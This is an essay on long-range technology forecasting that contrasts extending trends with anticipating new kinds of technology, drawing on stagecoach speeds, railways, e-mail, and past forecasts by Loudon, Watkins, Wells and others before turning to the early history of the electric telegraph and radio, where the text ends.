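# Extending Present Trends or Expecting New Kinds of Technology: Two Ways of Forecasting the Distant Future

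## What is the difference between extending a trend and predicting a new kind of thing?

Engineers, economists, government planners and novelists have all tried to predict what machines people will have decades or centuries ahead, and what they will do with them. Many start from the machines of their own day and imagine faster, larger, cheaper and more widely owned versions. Others imagine a machine that nobody has yet built, or a habit that nobody has yet formed. The two kinds of forecast are easy to tell apart in some cases and hard in others, because whether a machine counts as a new kind depends on how one describes it.

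### Basic terms

A forecast is a claim about the future that is definite enough for someone to check later. "Coaches between London and York will average 12 miles an hour in 1850" is a forecast, but "Travel will improve" is too vague to count as one. A forecast's horizon is the number of years between the date it is made and the date it is about, so the York forecast, made in 1800, has a horizon of fifty years. A forecast's metric is the quantity whose trend the forecaster follows. The metric in the York forecast is speed, and other common metrics are cost and range.

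Trend extrapolation forecasts by assuming that a quantity will keep changing as it has so far. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (Tsai, Berleant and colleagues, 2023) reviews the formal version, in which the forecaster fits a line or curve to past data and extends it past the last data point. It contrasts such quantitative methods with qualitative ones that draw on expert judgment, such as the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts answers questionnaires to try to reach a consensus. But people can also extrapolate without numbers. An expert on a panel may do it by intuition, as does an illustrator who draws the next century's ships as longer versions of today's.

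A categorical change is the arrival of a new kind of device, mechanism or use, rather than an increase or improvement in an existing kind. The economist Joseph Schumpeter had this contrast in mind in *Creative Destruction*, a chapter of *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), which describes transport "from the mail-coach to the airplane" as a history of revolutions. Later writers on industry drew a similar distinction between radical technical change, which alters the knowledge a product is based on, and incremental change, which refines the product in the direction it was already developing.

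A retrofuturist forecast is a picture of the future that someone made in an earlier period. It is different from retrofuturism, an art and design movement that took shape in the 1970s, whose members deliberately imitate such pictures. A magazine artist in 1900 who drew the city of 2000 was guessing and could be wrong, but a designer who draws brass airships today is not guessing, so the designer's drawing is no evidence about how well people forecast.

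### Four questions about a coach

A forecaster in England around 1800 who wanted to know the future of the horse-drawn coach could ask at least four questions: how fast it would go (metric), what would pull it (mechanism), what travel was for (function), and how people would live once travel was cheap (use).

The speed question looks the simplest. Rosevear (2024), in *Sorry, you’ll have to walk!*, a history of travel drawn from old diaries, puts the typical stagecoach at 8 miles an hour by 1800 and 10 by 1830. Bogart, in *The Transport Revolution in Industrializing Britain*, covers a longer period and estimates average journey speeds, including stops, of 1.96 miles an hour around 1700, 2.61 around 1750 and 7.96 around 1820. Speeds therefore grew about 1.6 per cent a year from 1750 to 1820.

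Suppose someone in 1820 extends this growth to 1870. They would predict a speed between 17 and 18 miles an hour if they assumed it kept rising by the same percentage each year, but just under 12 if they assumed it kept rising by the same number of miles an hour each decade. Both calculations use the same two data points, which is why Tsai and colleagues stress that success in this kind of work depends on choosing a suitable curve.

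Which forecast was right depends on whether it was about coaches or travellers. The straight line did well for coaches. An article from about 1861 in Charles Dickens's magazine *All the Year Round*, reproduced by Dickens Journals Online, recalls that they reached ten or twelve miles an hour and that there "the rate of fast travelling stopped" until the railway came. The percentage curve came closer for people who travelled by rail around 1870. They averaged 23.2 miles an hour by Bogart's estimate, and the curve was about a quarter too low. The speed of coaches and the speed of travellers had been the same measure in 1820, but fifty years later they were different.

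Even past trends can be uncertain. The University of Cambridge's *Fixing the roads* (2026) describes a study of nearly 100 travellers' diaries in which Bogart, Rosevear and a colleague found that stagecoach speeds doubled, from 4 to 8 miles an hour, between the early 1700s and the early 1800s. Bogart's earlier series shows speeds quadrupling over roughly the same period. Different ways of counting stops may explain part of the gap, but extending the two trends would produce quite different forecasts. The diarists also rarely mentioned speed and wrote instead about comfort and safety. Most of them were making short trips in private vehicles, so passengers on long-distance coaches may have cared more about speed, but choosing it as the metric still involves a judgment about what matters in travel.

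In 1813 the American engineer Oliver Evans predicted the right mechanism for rail travel, though he still called the vehicle a stage. He wrote that people would one day travel "in stages moved by steam engines", running on railways, and get from Washington to New York in a day. American Heritage's *Industrial Revolutionary* (2025) notes that work on the first real American railway line began only in 1828, nine years after Evans died. A fuller quotation in the magazine Farm Collector shows that he expected a speed of 15 or 20 miles an hour, which he thought was almost as fast as birds fly. British trains later averaged somewhat more than that.

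The function of travel changed least. People in 1800 travelled to trade, collect rents, find work and see relatives, and rail passengers in 1870 travelled for the same reasons.

People's use of transport changed a great deal. Rosevear estimates that the diarists' regular dealings were within 10 to 15 miles of home, since they had to be back by night. By 1860, according to the article in Dickens's magazine, United Kingdom railways carried over 163 million passengers a year, nearly six journeys for every inhabitant. Third-class fares helped, since by Bogart's figures they were about a quarter of the 1800 stagecoach fare after adjusting for inflation. Schumpeter went further and held that a railway through new country "upsets all conditions of location" (quoted in Dallas Fed, 2001). People then have to work out again where it pays to farm, build or live.

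| Level | Question | Coach, about 1800 | Railway, about 1860–70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric | How fast does it go? | About 8 miles an hour | About 23 miles an hour |
| Mechanism | What pulls it? | Horses | A steam locomotive |
| Function | What is travel for? | Trade, work, visits | Trade, work, visits |
| Use | How do people live with it? | Regular contacts within 10 to 15 miles | Nearly six rail journeys a year per inhabitant |

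### Changes of degree that are also changes of kind

The railway was new in both mechanism and use, so most people would call it a new kind of thing. Bogart calls rail travel "a new good". Other inventions are new only in mechanism or only in use.

The omnibus is a good example of a change that a forecaster who watched only engines and speeds would have missed. In 1829 a coach operator named Shillibeer began running a regular service from the London suburb of Paddington to the Bank of England. His omnibus was a horse-drawn box on wheels with a door at the back, long benches inside and a conductor selling tickets, and it stopped at the kerb wherever passengers wanted. As a machine it was barely an advance on the short-distance stagecoach. Yet Rosevear dates daily commuting from these vehicles, which by 1836 offered 188,000 seats a week to the Bank alone. The shilling fare limited them to better-paid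 clerks and tradesmen, and most people who worked in the city still walked, but those who could pay could now live beyond walking distance of their daily work.

Steam power shows the opposite relation, in which an improvement in one device makes a different device possible. James Watt's engines were too heavy for their power to move themselves, let alone a carriage. Two engines of Watt's type at the Philadelphia waterworks each had a cylinder 32 inches across with a six-foot stroke, and each produced twelve horsepower. Evans's high-pressure engine of 1802 produced about five horsepower from a cylinder some six inches across and eighteen inches long, which is more than forty times as much power for the same cylinder volume. This was a very large improvement in a familiar metric, and it also created a possible replacement for the horses that pulled coaches.

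Whether a car is a faster coach or a new kind of thing depends on whether we compare function, mechanism or use. Its function was close to that of the postchaise, a light carriage for hire that, as Rosevear puts it, would go "wherever and whenever you wanted", at 9 to 18 pence a mile. Its mechanism was new compared with anything a horse pulled, though Evans had already driven a seventeen-ton steam dredge on wheels through the streets of Philadelphia. Its use was hardly new at first. Early cars were expensive toys, and the trade in horse-drawn vehicles survived comfortably until mass production made cars cheap. So a person who predicted "a carriage without horses" could have been right about the machine without foreseeing the suburbs, commuting and shopping that came with it decades later.

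E-mail is harder to classify. It looks like faster post, since it carries a written message from one person to another, and its mechanism was not very new either. *The Evolution of ARPANET email* (Hardy, 1996), a history thesis, describes how in 1971 the programmer Ray Tomlinson sent the first message between two computers on the ARPANET, a research network funded by the US Defense Department. Tomlinson had joined two existing programs. One left messages for other users of the same computer, which people had been doing for nearly a decade, and the other copied files across the network. He called the result "a natural extension".

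Hardy nevertheless calls network e-mail "completely unanticipated". The two descriptions do not really conflict, because e-mail was a small technical step that changed what people thought a computer network was for. The planners had built the network so that researchers could run programs and use data on distant machines, but one user later described e-mail as "by far the biggest use of the Net". J.C.R. Licklider, who first promoted the network within the agency, wrote a paper in 1960 imagining a network of "thinking centers" that shared huge memories and sophisticated software. Hardy finds no mention of messages between people in that paper or in Licklider's later memorandum on the network. Hardy suggests that messages may have seemed too trivial a job for such costly machines when the post, the telephone and telex were already available. This argument relies on what a handful of planning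 documents leave out, so it cannot prove that nobody thought of e-mail.

### What counts as categorical

Whether a technology is a new kind of thing depends on how we describe it. If we describe it by a metric such as speed, nothing is new, because a railway and a coach are both points on the same chart. Almost nothing is new in function either, because people have always wanted to travel and send messages. The interesting disagreements are about whether a technology works in a new way or is used in a new way.

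From here on, "categorical change" refers to mechanism unless otherwise stated. A change is categorical when something that did not do the job before now does the main work. When the novelty lies in what people do with a device, as with the omnibus and e-mail, it is called a new use. Better steel springs were a new component of the coach, but they do not count as a categorical change because horses still did the pulling. The rule leaves room for argument, since one could group steam and petrol engines together as machines that turn heat into motion, which makes the car look less original. A forecaster can at least decide how broadly to define a mechanism before the results are in, so that nobody can redescribe a miss as a hit afterwards.

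The distinction can have practical consequences. Turnpike trusts, the bodies that ran Britain's toll roads, borrowed money against future tolls. A lender in 1820 who correctly expected travellers to move nearly three times as fast by 1870, but assumed they would do it in coaches, would have badly misjudged the loan. Schumpeter also remarked that "it is not the owner of stage-coaches who builds railways".

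### Why the horizon matters

Over five years, a forecaster can usually assume that the mechanism will stay the same. Most of the coaches, roads and inns of 1805 already existed in 1800, and at 1.6 per cent growth a year, a coach speed of 8 miles an hour rises by only about two-thirds of a mile an hour in five years. The same growth from 1820 gives a speed of roughly 190 miles an hour in 2020. No team of horses can go that fast, so a forecaster who gives that number has either made a mistake or assumed, perhaps without noticing, that something other than a horse will be pulling.

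The chance that a new mechanism will displace the old one also accumulates over time. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance is one in ten each decade. It is then about 5 per cent over five years, 41 per cent over fifty and 88 per cent over two hundred. Real chances are not constant, and finding out how often trends actually break requires data. But unless the chance falls towards zero, leaving out new mechanisms is a small omission in a five-year forecast and probably a decisive one in a two-hundred-year forecast.

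Even over a short horizon, extending a trend can miss a new kind of thing. Tomlinson's message came only three years after the June 1968 plan that led to the ARPANET, partly because he needed only two programs that already existed. Railways needed land, acts of Parliament and, by 1870, some £232 million of capital, so observers had years to see them coming. How far ahead a forecaster can ignore new kinds of thing depends partly on how long they take to build.

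## What did people in the past expect the future to contain?

Between the 1820s and the 1960s, people who pictured the distant future imagined both faster versions of the machines around them and familiar machines doing jobs that people or horses had always done. Under the rule above, the second kind of prediction counts as a categorical change, because something new does the main work. These forecasters seldom imagined a mechanism that had no working predecessor in their own day, and many of them left household life almost unchanged. Some were exceptions to both patterns, though, and the old forecasts that editors still reprint are a badly skewed sample of what people predicted.

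### Steam surgeons and wax letters

*The Mummy!*, an English novel that Jane Webb (later Mrs. Loudon) published in 1827, is set in 2126 and full of machines. Eden's *Book Review* quotes many of the descriptions at length. Steam cannon fire the post inside balls, and a hollow wooden ball flies ahead of each one, whistling through a hole in its side to warn people out of the way. In court, clerks wind up automaton barristers and push written briefs into holes in their bodies. Each hole is for a different language, and one lord who picks the wrong hole hears his case in French. A steam engine milks the cows, and a prison keeps a steam surgeon that, once wound up, stops bleeding and puts on bandages.

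Loudon's surgeon and barrister are new kinds of machine because they do work that only trained people could do before, but she built them from steam and clockwork, which were old by 1827 and familiar to her readers. Her heroes carry a galvanic battery and use its electricity to revive an Egyptian mummy, yet the nation's letters still travel as solid objects, only faster. (A "telegraphic machine" brings news in one scene, but in 1827 the word usually meant a tower with moving arms.) The whistling ball is the cleverest detail, because Loudon asked what trouble her cannon would cause and supplied a remedy. Eden compares this to guessing that cars would need traffic lights.

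Loudon deliberately kept a monarch, nobles and servants in 2126, because she believed that human life stays essentially the same. She argued for this view in the book. In the introduction, a spirit tells the narrator that "habits vary, but nature endures". In the first chapter, England passes through aristocracy, democracy and anarchy before the people beg the old royal family to return. Loudon also used the idea for several jokes. Universal education has reached the servants, for example, and they talk in absurdly learned language.

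French artists around 1900 imagined the future by extending the uses of the phonograph, as Loudon had done with steam. According to Language Log's *Past Futures* (2024), a toy manufacturer in Lyon named Armand Gervais commissioned a set of cards, now known as *En l'an 2000*, for the Paris exhibition of 1900. Jean-Marc Côté drew the first fifty, and collectors know of at least 78. On one card, people exchange talking pictures using wax cylinders and foot pedals. On others, they send each other spoken letters or listen to the newspaper on a cylinder. These messages are in sound instead of writing, but somebody still has to deliver them. One reader of the Language Log post points out that subscribers could already hear the news by telephone in the 1890s, in which case the artists' newspaper of 2000 was less advanced than a service of their own time.

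### Two forecasts for the twentieth century

Two writers published serious forecasts of the new century within about a year of each other. The first was John Elfreth Watkins Jr., who, according to The Saturday Evening Post (2011), wrote a page of predictions in the Ladies' Home Journal (1900). Watkins had asked experts at American scientific institutions what they expected in their own fields by 2001.

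Many of their predictions were just for faster or larger versions of things that already existed. Express trains would run at 150 miles an hour and travel from New York to San Francisco in a day and a night. Ships would reach Liverpool from New York in two days, at more than a mile a minute, a speed no passenger liner ever reached. Strawberries would be as large as apples, peas as large as beets and roses as large as cabbages.

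Other answers are much more impressive. Wireless telephone circuits would span the world, so that a husband in the middle of the Atlantic could talk to his wife in Chicago, and calls would connect without an operator. Newspapers would print photographs of a battle in China an hour after it happened. Audiences in American theatres would watch and hear European coronations live, because cameras would be "connected electrically" with distant screens. Inventors had already sent messages by wireless and photographs over short distances by wire, but the forecast of live pictures went further. It is a functional forecast, meaning that it names a task people will be able to do without describing the device that will do it.

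The second writer was the novelist H. G. Wells, whose book of forecasts first appeared in 1901. Wells (1902), in *Anticipations*, complained that people had almost always written about the future as fiction, and tried instead to reason from causes. For example, in his chapter on cities, he admitted that he had once forecast London's growth by simple proportion, assuming that if the population had multiplied by seven in one century, it would do so again in the next. He dropped this method and asked what had limited the size of cities.

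Wells's answer was the working day. He assumed that people would not spend more than an hour travelling each way, so a city could reach only as far as they could go in an hour. Its greatest area is then

area = π × (speed × 1 hour)²

If people are willing to travel an hour to the centre, a city where they walk at 4 miles an hour can cover about 50 square miles. Cheap transport at 30 miles an hour increases that to more than 2,800 square miles. Railways had so far packed people into the centres of cities, but faster local transport would let them spread out again. Wells concluded that Londoners of 2000 might choose homes across much of southern England. A forecaster who only extended the population curve would have expected ever taller and more crowded tenements, as Wells himself once had.

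Wells reasoned about roads in much the same way. Horse traffic would get in the way of lorries, private cars and motor buses, so bus companies would press for roads of their own. These roads would separate the two directions of traffic and cross one another on bridges. Wells also noticed that features of an old technology can survive in a new one. He wrote that before every engine "trots the ghost of a superseded horse". Early engineers had set locomotives on tramways as wide as a horse-drawn cart, and this width became the standard gauge, which kept trains cramped and slow.

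Watkins and Wells disagreed about submarines. Watkins expected boats that could stay under water for days and destroy a whole navy. Wells could not picture a submarine doing anything except "suffocate its crew and founder at sea". Both men expected aircraft but missed their main civilian use. Watkins thought airships would be deadly in war but would never compete with trains and ships for passengers or freight. Wells expected people to fly, but he put the subject in a footnote because he thought human beings get giddy and have to come down to earth to live.

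### Pocket telephones and family helicopters

In 1919 W. K. Haselden drew a cartoon for the Mirror, a British newspaper, in which people carry telephones in their pockets. The joke is that the telephones ring at awkward moments. The blog post *What If We All Had Pocket Telephones* (2022) praises the guess and points out that everyone in the cartoon wears the clothes of 1919.

In *Asking the wrong questions*, Evans describes a bolder invention. His grandfather, the science fiction writer Will Jenkins, published a story in 1946 about a worldwide network of computers that starts sending people information they have not asked for. Evans also looks at a 1964 study in which RAND, an American research institute, polled experts about the coming decades. The experts expected automatic doctors, household robots and machine translation by 1990, but thought faxing newspapers to people's homes might take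 until 2020. They did not list general-purpose computing, the internet or mobile phones.

American magazines offered more cheerful futures. In *Technological predictions*, Wang cites a two-person helicopter that Popular Mechanics promised its readers in 1951. It would burn almost any fuel and land on the lawn, and the illustration shows its owner pushing it into the garage. In 1950 the same magazine predicted that in 2000 neighbours would gossip about an old woman who preferred her comforter to a blanket of puffed glass.

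| Forecast | What it extended | What it held fixed | What was new in kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loudon, 1827, for 2126 | Steam, clockwork, balloons | Monarch, nobles, servants | Machines as surgeons and barristers |
| *En l'an 2000* cards, about 1900 | The phonograph | Dress, servants, delivery by hand | Talking pictures in place of letters |
| Watkins, 1900, for 2001 | Trains, ships, electricity, fruit | The wife at home | Live pictures from abroad, worldwide wireless telephones |
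| Wells, 1901, for the twentieth century | Motor vehicles, moving pavements | The wife as household manager | Cities spread across whole regions (a new use) |
| Haselden, 1919, no date given | The telephone | Dress and everything else | A telephone in every pocket (a new use) |
| Popular Mechanics, 1950–51 | The helicopter, new materials | The suburban home, pressure to conform | Flying in place of driving |
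| RAND panel, 1964 | Automation | The printed newspaper | Household robots, machines as doctors |

### One machine at a time

Haselden's cartoon shows the common habit of changing one technology and keeping all the others the same. His characters can carry their telephones anywhere, but they cannot silence them, send a text or let a caller leave a message. Those features came when the pocket telephone also became a computer. It may be unfair to judge the cartoon as a forecast, since Haselden meant it as a joke and never said how far ahead he was looking.

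The RAND experts had no such excuse. Evans explains that they went wrong mainly by thinking about automation one job at a time, and less by missing a particular gadget. They asked when one machine would deliver the newspaper and when another would diagnose patients. They did not see that one kind of machine, the programmable computer, would take over many of these jobs, so engineers would never need to build most of the separate devices.

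Forecasters could avoid this habit when they tried. Watkins expected cars to replace horses, and predicted fewer houseflies because there would be no stables. He also expected armed airships, so he predicted that forts would have steel roofs. Loudon's whistling ball came from the same sort of thinking. The forecaster only had to take one prediction as given and ask what else would follow from it, which required no knowledge of future science.

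Forecasters also tend to expect too much of the newest technology. In 1900 that was electricity, and Watkins's experts expected it to be widely used. Farmers would warm the soil with electric wires, shine electric lights on their vegetables at night and kill weeds with a current. Doctors would use a current to drive drugs through the skin. Wells was equally enthusiastic about the moving platforms at the Paris exhibition. He imagined seven of them side by side in a London railway tunnel, each going 4 miles an hour faster than the last, so that the fastest would carry passengers at 28 miles an hour. Today moving walkways are mostly used in airports and move at less than walking pace.

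In *Why Futurism Has a Cultural Blindspot* (Nautilus, 2015), Tom Vanderbilt attributes this to what people notice. New devices attract attention, which forecasters easily mistake for a sign of future importance. People pay less attention to older technology, even as its use keeps growing. Vanderbilt cites the historian David Edgerton's observation that the world got more power from coal around 2000 than in 1900. Watkins's experts had expected people to stop heating and cooking with coal because it would be scarce and electricity from water power would be cheaper.

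One mistaken hope can also make many forecasts fail. Wang suggests that many failed predictions of the 1950s might have come true if energy had become extremely cheap, as many people then expected it to with nuclear power. If so, that decade's failed predictions are weaker evidence against speculation than they seem, because many of them share a single cause.

### Offices without women

Critics most often fault past forecasts for missing social change. Vanderbilt describes a 1960s film about the office of the future that got fax machines and similar equipment about right but showed no women in the office. Evans gives an example from his own family. Jenkins had imagined something close to the internet in 1946, but in the 1950s he could not understand why his daughter wanted to work.

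Psychologists have found a related bias on a smaller scale. In an experiment that Vanderbilt reports, some people said how much they would pay to see their current favourite band in ten years, and others said how much they would pay now to see their favourite band from ten years ago. The first group offered substantially more, as if their tastes had stopped changing. The experiment covers only personal taste over a decade, so it cannot by itself explain why forecasters get whole societies wrong over a century. But it suggests that people underrate this sort of change even when they have just lived through some of it.

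Holding customs fixed is sometimes a reasonable choice. When readers of Language Log laughed at the *En l'an 2000* artists for dressing the people of 2000 in the fashions of 1900, one objected that the present value of something is a good guess if you have no idea which way it will move. Another replied that fashions had always changed, so this guess was certain to be wrong. I think both had a point. The present value may well give the smallest average error even when it is sure to be wrong, but an artist has to draw a particular hat, and viewers will take it as part of the forecast.

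Some past forecasters also predicted social change, though they have been accused of ignoring it. In 1901 Wells predicted the disappearance of household servants, which one Language Log reader later called "completely unexpected". He thought that few women would still accept such work, and that electric cooking, piped hot water and easily cleaned rooms would make it unnecessary. He mistakenly left the wife in charge of the remaining housework, though even this was accurate for a while. Vanderbilt cites two social psychologists who argue that the washing machine at first led middle-class women to take over their servants' jobs. Watkins's experts expected free university education for men and women, and free school lunches, eyeglasses and dental care for poor children, but they still pictured the wife in her boudoir.

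### How often Wells was right

The Wilson Quarterly's *A Solid B+ for Prediction* reports the best-known attempt to score *Anticipations*. In 2007 Paul Crabtree, a retired federal analyst, judged about 80 per cent of the book's dozens of predictions at least partly right and 60 per cent "extremely accurate". The successes included the shift of passengers from rail to road, the decline of marriage and the spread of English. This is a remarkable result for predictions reaching up to a hundred years ahead, and it suggests that such long-range forecasts are not always quaint.

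The score depends partly on Crabtree's judgment, however. Wells wrote continuous argument, so Crabtree had to decide where one prediction stopped and the next began. He also had to decide what counted as "partly right." Wells thought New York would probably reach 40 million people, and its metropolitan area had 19 million at the time of The Wilson Quarterly's article. A grader could count that prediction as right because Wells expected enormous growth, or as wrong because his figure was about twice the actual population.

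A hit rate, the share of a forecaster's predictions that came true, also doesn't count the important developments that the forecaster never mentioned. If a book makes fifty predictions and forty come true, it scores 80 per cent whether it left out one great change of the century or twenty. The Wilson Quarterly remarks that Wells apparently never considered that women might go out to work in nearly the same numbers as men. Since he made no prediction about it, the oversight may not have lowered his hit rate.

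### Which old forecasts people still read

Many of the best-known pictures of the future were never meant as forecasts. Loudon wrote *The Mummy!* to earn a living, and her courtroom scene makes fun of lawyers. Gervais wanted novelty cards for an exhibition. Even a story's date could be incidental. Louis-Sébastien Mercier set his French vision of the future in 2440, but the 1772 English translation was titled *Memoirs of the year two thousand five hundred*. The sixty-year change suggests that the translator did not think of the date as a prediction.

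Wells complained about this problem in 1901. A bibliographer had told him of more than a hundred books and pamphlets of fiction about the future, but he thought a great many were really warnings, ideals or arguments about the present. He could list only a handful of serious forecasts. SF Encyclopedia's *Prediction* similarly argues that later science fiction writers usually described what could happen and seldom claimed to know the future. It roughly estimates, without a count, that for every correct prediction a dozen were wrong or needed some stretching to fit. The estimate is still a useful check on lists that contain only the successes.

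Editors then choose from this mixed material. Bowler, in *A History of the Future*, observes that people seem to enjoy seeing how wrong earlier thinkers were. Wang takes his examples from the collection *The Wonderful Future that Never Was*, which he describes as a whimsical picture book and not a systematic survey. Editors can also favour successes. The Saturday Evening Post wrote that Watkins "deserves to be remembered" as a forecaster, and that most others are quickly forgotten. Readers will misjudge old forecasters if they know only failures, such as the personal helicopter, or only successes, such as the wireless telephone.

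What people seem to have expected also depends on the kind of source. Bowler notes that historians who read the novels of literary intellectuals see the early twentieth century as full of dread, while popular science magazines of the same period are full of optimism. He also describes cheap magazine stories that were little more than westerns with ray guns in place of six-shooters. Someone who read only those stories would conclude that people expected new weapons but little other change. To find out how well people forecast, a researcher would have to choose a set of forecasts before looking at how they turned out, as some later studies have tried to do.

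Claims that nobody foresaw an invention are especially easy to refute, because a single earlier prediction is enough. Wang writes that people did not see mobile phones coming, which may be true of the collection he read. But Haselden had drawn them in 1919, and an SF Encyclopedia entry notes that pocket-sized ones are in general use in Robert Heinlein's 1948 novel *Space Cadet*. The same entry says that many stories about the first Moon landing left out the television audience, but names three that included it, the earliest from 1918.

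## Were the electric telegraph and radio really unforeseen?

Writers described both the electric telegraph and radio in print before anyone could buy them, so the claim, often made, that nobody saw these inventions coming is false if taken literally. It is more useful to ask which parts of each invention people foresaw, and when. Four dates matter: when people first wished for the function, when experimenters knew of a physical effect that could provide it, when somebody proposed a device, and when people understood what its main use would be.

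### Needles that moved together

People wanted to send instant messages long before they had any means of doing so. The earliest clear account of the idea that Fahie could find for *A History of Electric Telegraphy to the Year 1837* (1884) is in a book of natural magic that the Neapolitan scholar Giambattista della Porta published in 1558. In the 1589 edition, Porta claimed he could write to a friend in prison using two compass needles, each set in a ring of letters. The Jesuit writer Famiano Strada made the idea famous in 1617. In his version, two friends magnetise their needles with the same stone and agree on a time. When one friend turns a needle to a letter, the other needle turns to the same letter, however far away it is. Strada thought such messages would be faster and safer than written letters, since robbers and rivers could not obstruct them.

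Real needles don't move together this way. In 1632 Galileo told a story about a man who offered to sell him the secret. Galileo asked for a trial across a room, and the seller objected that the effect was hardly visible at such a short distance. The English physician Thomas Browne tested the idea by marking two wooden circles with 23 letters each and fitting them with needles made from the same steel and touched with the same magnet. When he moved one needle, the other stayed still, though it was only a few inches away.

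Joseph Glanvill, an English clergyman, had read Browne and made the prediction anyway. In *The Vanity of Dogmatizing* (1661, revised 1665), he wrote that people might one day confer with the Indies by "sympathetic conveyances" as commonly as they wrote letters. He admitted that the needles might not work but hoped that "some other such way of magnetick efficiency" would. This was a good functional forecast. The telegraph that William Cooke and Charles Wheatstone patented in England in 1837 used magnetised needles that pointed to letters, although an electric current moved them. In 1847 a reader struck by the likeness sent The Spectator Joseph Addison's 1711 account of Strada's needles.

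But Glanvill could not say what the other way would be, and he gave no date beyond "some ages hence". In the same passage he suggested that people might travel to the Moon, buy wings as they bought boots, and turn grey hair young again. A reader in 1661 had no way to tell which of these would come true.

### Electricity along a wire

By the late 1740s, experimenters knew how to send electricity over a distance, an effect that could carry real messages. The history essay *An Expeditious Method of Conveying Intelligence* (2016) describes how the Abbé Nollet sent an electric shock through 180 soldiers of the French royal guard, and then through a mile-long chain of monks who held iron wires between them. Experimenters had also learned that metal wire carried electricity better than anything else they had tried.

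A design followed within a few years, in a letter signed "C. M." that the Scots Magazine printed in 1753 and from which the essay takes its title. The letter proposed stretching one wire for each letter of the alphabet between two places, with glass supports every twenty yards. The sender would touch a wire to an electrified gun barrel. At the far end, a ball hanging from that wire would attract a scrap of paper marked with its letter, and the receiver would write down each letter as its paper jumped. Bells of different sizes could replace the paper, and people could learn to recognise whole words by ear. C. M. expected readers to worry that the charge would leak away over several miles, and advised coating the wires with jeweller's cement. But the longest trial C. M. knew of had used only thirty or forty yards of wire.

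Nobody has established who C. M. was. The physicist Sir David Brewster believed in December 1858 that he was a Charles Marshall, and in October 1859 that he was a Charles Morrison. Fahie doubted both identifications.

Others had similar ideas. In 1773 Louis Odier, a Geneva physician, told a lady that he had an idea for conversing with the emperor of China in less than half an hour, but that he lacked the courage to begin the experiments that winter. Four years later, the Italian physicist Alessandro Volta described in a letter an iron wire running on wooden posts from Como to Milan. He thought he could fire a pistol in Milan by discharging a jar of electricity in Como. Some Italian scholars later called this the first step towards the electric telegraph. When Fahie obtained the letter, he was disappointed to find only a plan to fire a pistol. Volta had described how to produce an electrical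 effect at a distance, with most of the device needed for a telegraph, but he did not mention sending messages.

In the 1790s, meanwhile, France built an optical telegraph, a chain of towers with movable arms. An operator in each tower watched the next one through a telescope and copied its signals. By 1800, then, a government could send messages quickly over long distances, at least in clear weather. An electric telegraph would still be a categorical change, since electricity would carry the message, but it would appeal to governments mainly because it worked at night and in fog.

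### A working line in 1816

In 1816 Francis Ronalds, an Englishman in his twenties, built an electric telegraph in his family's garden in Hammersmith. *The bicentennial of Francis Ronalds's electric telegraph* (2016), by his relative Beverley Ronalds, describes his two main trials. He first strung 13 kilometres of iron wire back and forth between two frames and found that signals passed through it almost instantly. He then buried a 160-metre line, with the wire inside glass tubes to keep out damp.

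Ronalds needed only one wire because a clock at each end showed the letters in turn. Each clock turned a dial with twenty divisions behind a plate that showed one division at a time. The sender kept the wire charged, which held two lightweight balls apart at both ends. When the right letter came into view, the sender discharged the wire, the balls fell together, and the receiver noted the letter on the other dial. Other inventors continued to use C. M.'s more expensive arrangement of one wire per letter. Encyclopaedia Britannica recorded in 1860 that a Mr Alexander had shown such a telegraph in Edinburgh as late as 1837.

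The clocks also made the system slow. The dial turned once a minute, so the sender waited about half a minute for each letter on average. Ronalds therefore made a code book in which three numbers stood for a word or a whole message. By Fahie's figures, sending three numbers took 54 seconds on average.

On 11 July 1816 Ronalds offered his electric telegraph to Lord Melville, who ran the Admiralty. John Barrow, its secretary, answered on 5 August that "telegraphs of any kind are now wholly unnecessary" and that the Admiralty would adopt no other than the one it had. The American Physical Society quotes this reply without the word "now" and takes it as proof of a remarkable lack of foresight. The word matters because the long war with France had ended the year before and, by the society's own account, the Admiralty had just installed a new semaphore. Fahie adds that the refusal came before any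 official had met Ronalds, when only a few people knew how the invention worked. Ronalds's letter had said only that the idea came to him during "some electrical experiments", so Barrow may not have known that the telegraph he was declining to buy was electric.

Historians disagree about how much this refusal delayed the telegraph. Ronalds maintained in 1860 that a fair trial would have given the government an effective instrument, which engineers could then have improved. Beverley Ronalds also thinks the refusal postponed useful experience. But she quotes a French treatise of 1849 that named two basic obstacles: keeping the clocks in step and finding something better than static electricity. The missing science came later. Hans Ørsted showed in 1820 that an electric current moves a magnetic needle, the electromagnet followed within a few years, Georg Ohm published his law of current and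 resistance in 1827, and John Daniell made a reliable battery in 1836. In 1837 Cooke and Wheatstone patented their telegraph, and Samuel Morse filed notice of his own in the United States.

It is also unclear how much the later inventors owed to Ronalds. Beverley Ronalds writes that all three knew of his work and that Cooke had even operated the Hammersmith telegraph. But Fahie prints an 1866 letter in which Cooke told Ronalds how fortunate it would have been "if I had known of your labours in 1837". Cooke had either forgotten Ronalds's work or seen less of it than the family believed.

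Ronalds understood the telegraph's uses well. In a booklet of 1823 he asked why kings should not hold councils in Brighton with ministers in London, why fog should help debtors escape, and why separated lovers should have to rely on pens and post. He wanted "electrical conversazione offices" all over the kingdom. He also warned that signals would slow down in long buried wires, an effect that telegraph engineers rediscovered about thirty years later. He did not mention controlling trains, although railways became the telegraph's first customers, but in 1823 no public railway yet used steam locomotives to carry passengers.

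Even after the telegraph worked, people still doubted that it would make money. According to American Heritage's *Hindsight, Foresight, and No Sight*, the US Postmaster General declined to buy the rights to Morse's system in 1845 because he did not believe that any rate of postage would cover its costs.

In *The Mummy!*, Loudon had the England of 2126 send its post by steam cannon, although a working electric telegraph had already existed for eleven years when she wrote. She may never have heard of it, since Ronalds had printed his booklet only for private distribution. Her omission shows how little the idea had spread, but it doesn't show that no one in 1827 could have thought of it. In 1816 the English experimenter Andrew Crosse predicted that electricity would carry thoughts instantly to the "uttermost ends of the earth", and a lasting Atlantic cable was working fifty years later.

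### Messages without wires

Strada's needles had no wire between them, so in one respect they were closer to radio than to the telegraph. Sewall (1903), in *Wireless Telegraphy*, lists under "Prophecy" the Scottish inventor James Bowman Lindsay, who calculated in 1854 that stations in Britain could signal across the Atlantic without a wire. Lindsay planned to pass current through the sea, so he predicted wireless signalling but not the use of radio waves.

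The right mechanism came from the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, whose 1865 theory implied that electric and magnetic disturbances travel through space as waves at the speed of light. In 1887 Heinrich Hertz, working in Germany, began to produce such waves with electric sparks. He detected them across a room by the smaller sparks they caused in a loop of wire. People had been asking for what radio does since at least 1558, but nobody before Maxwell could have given a sound reason to expect radio waves.

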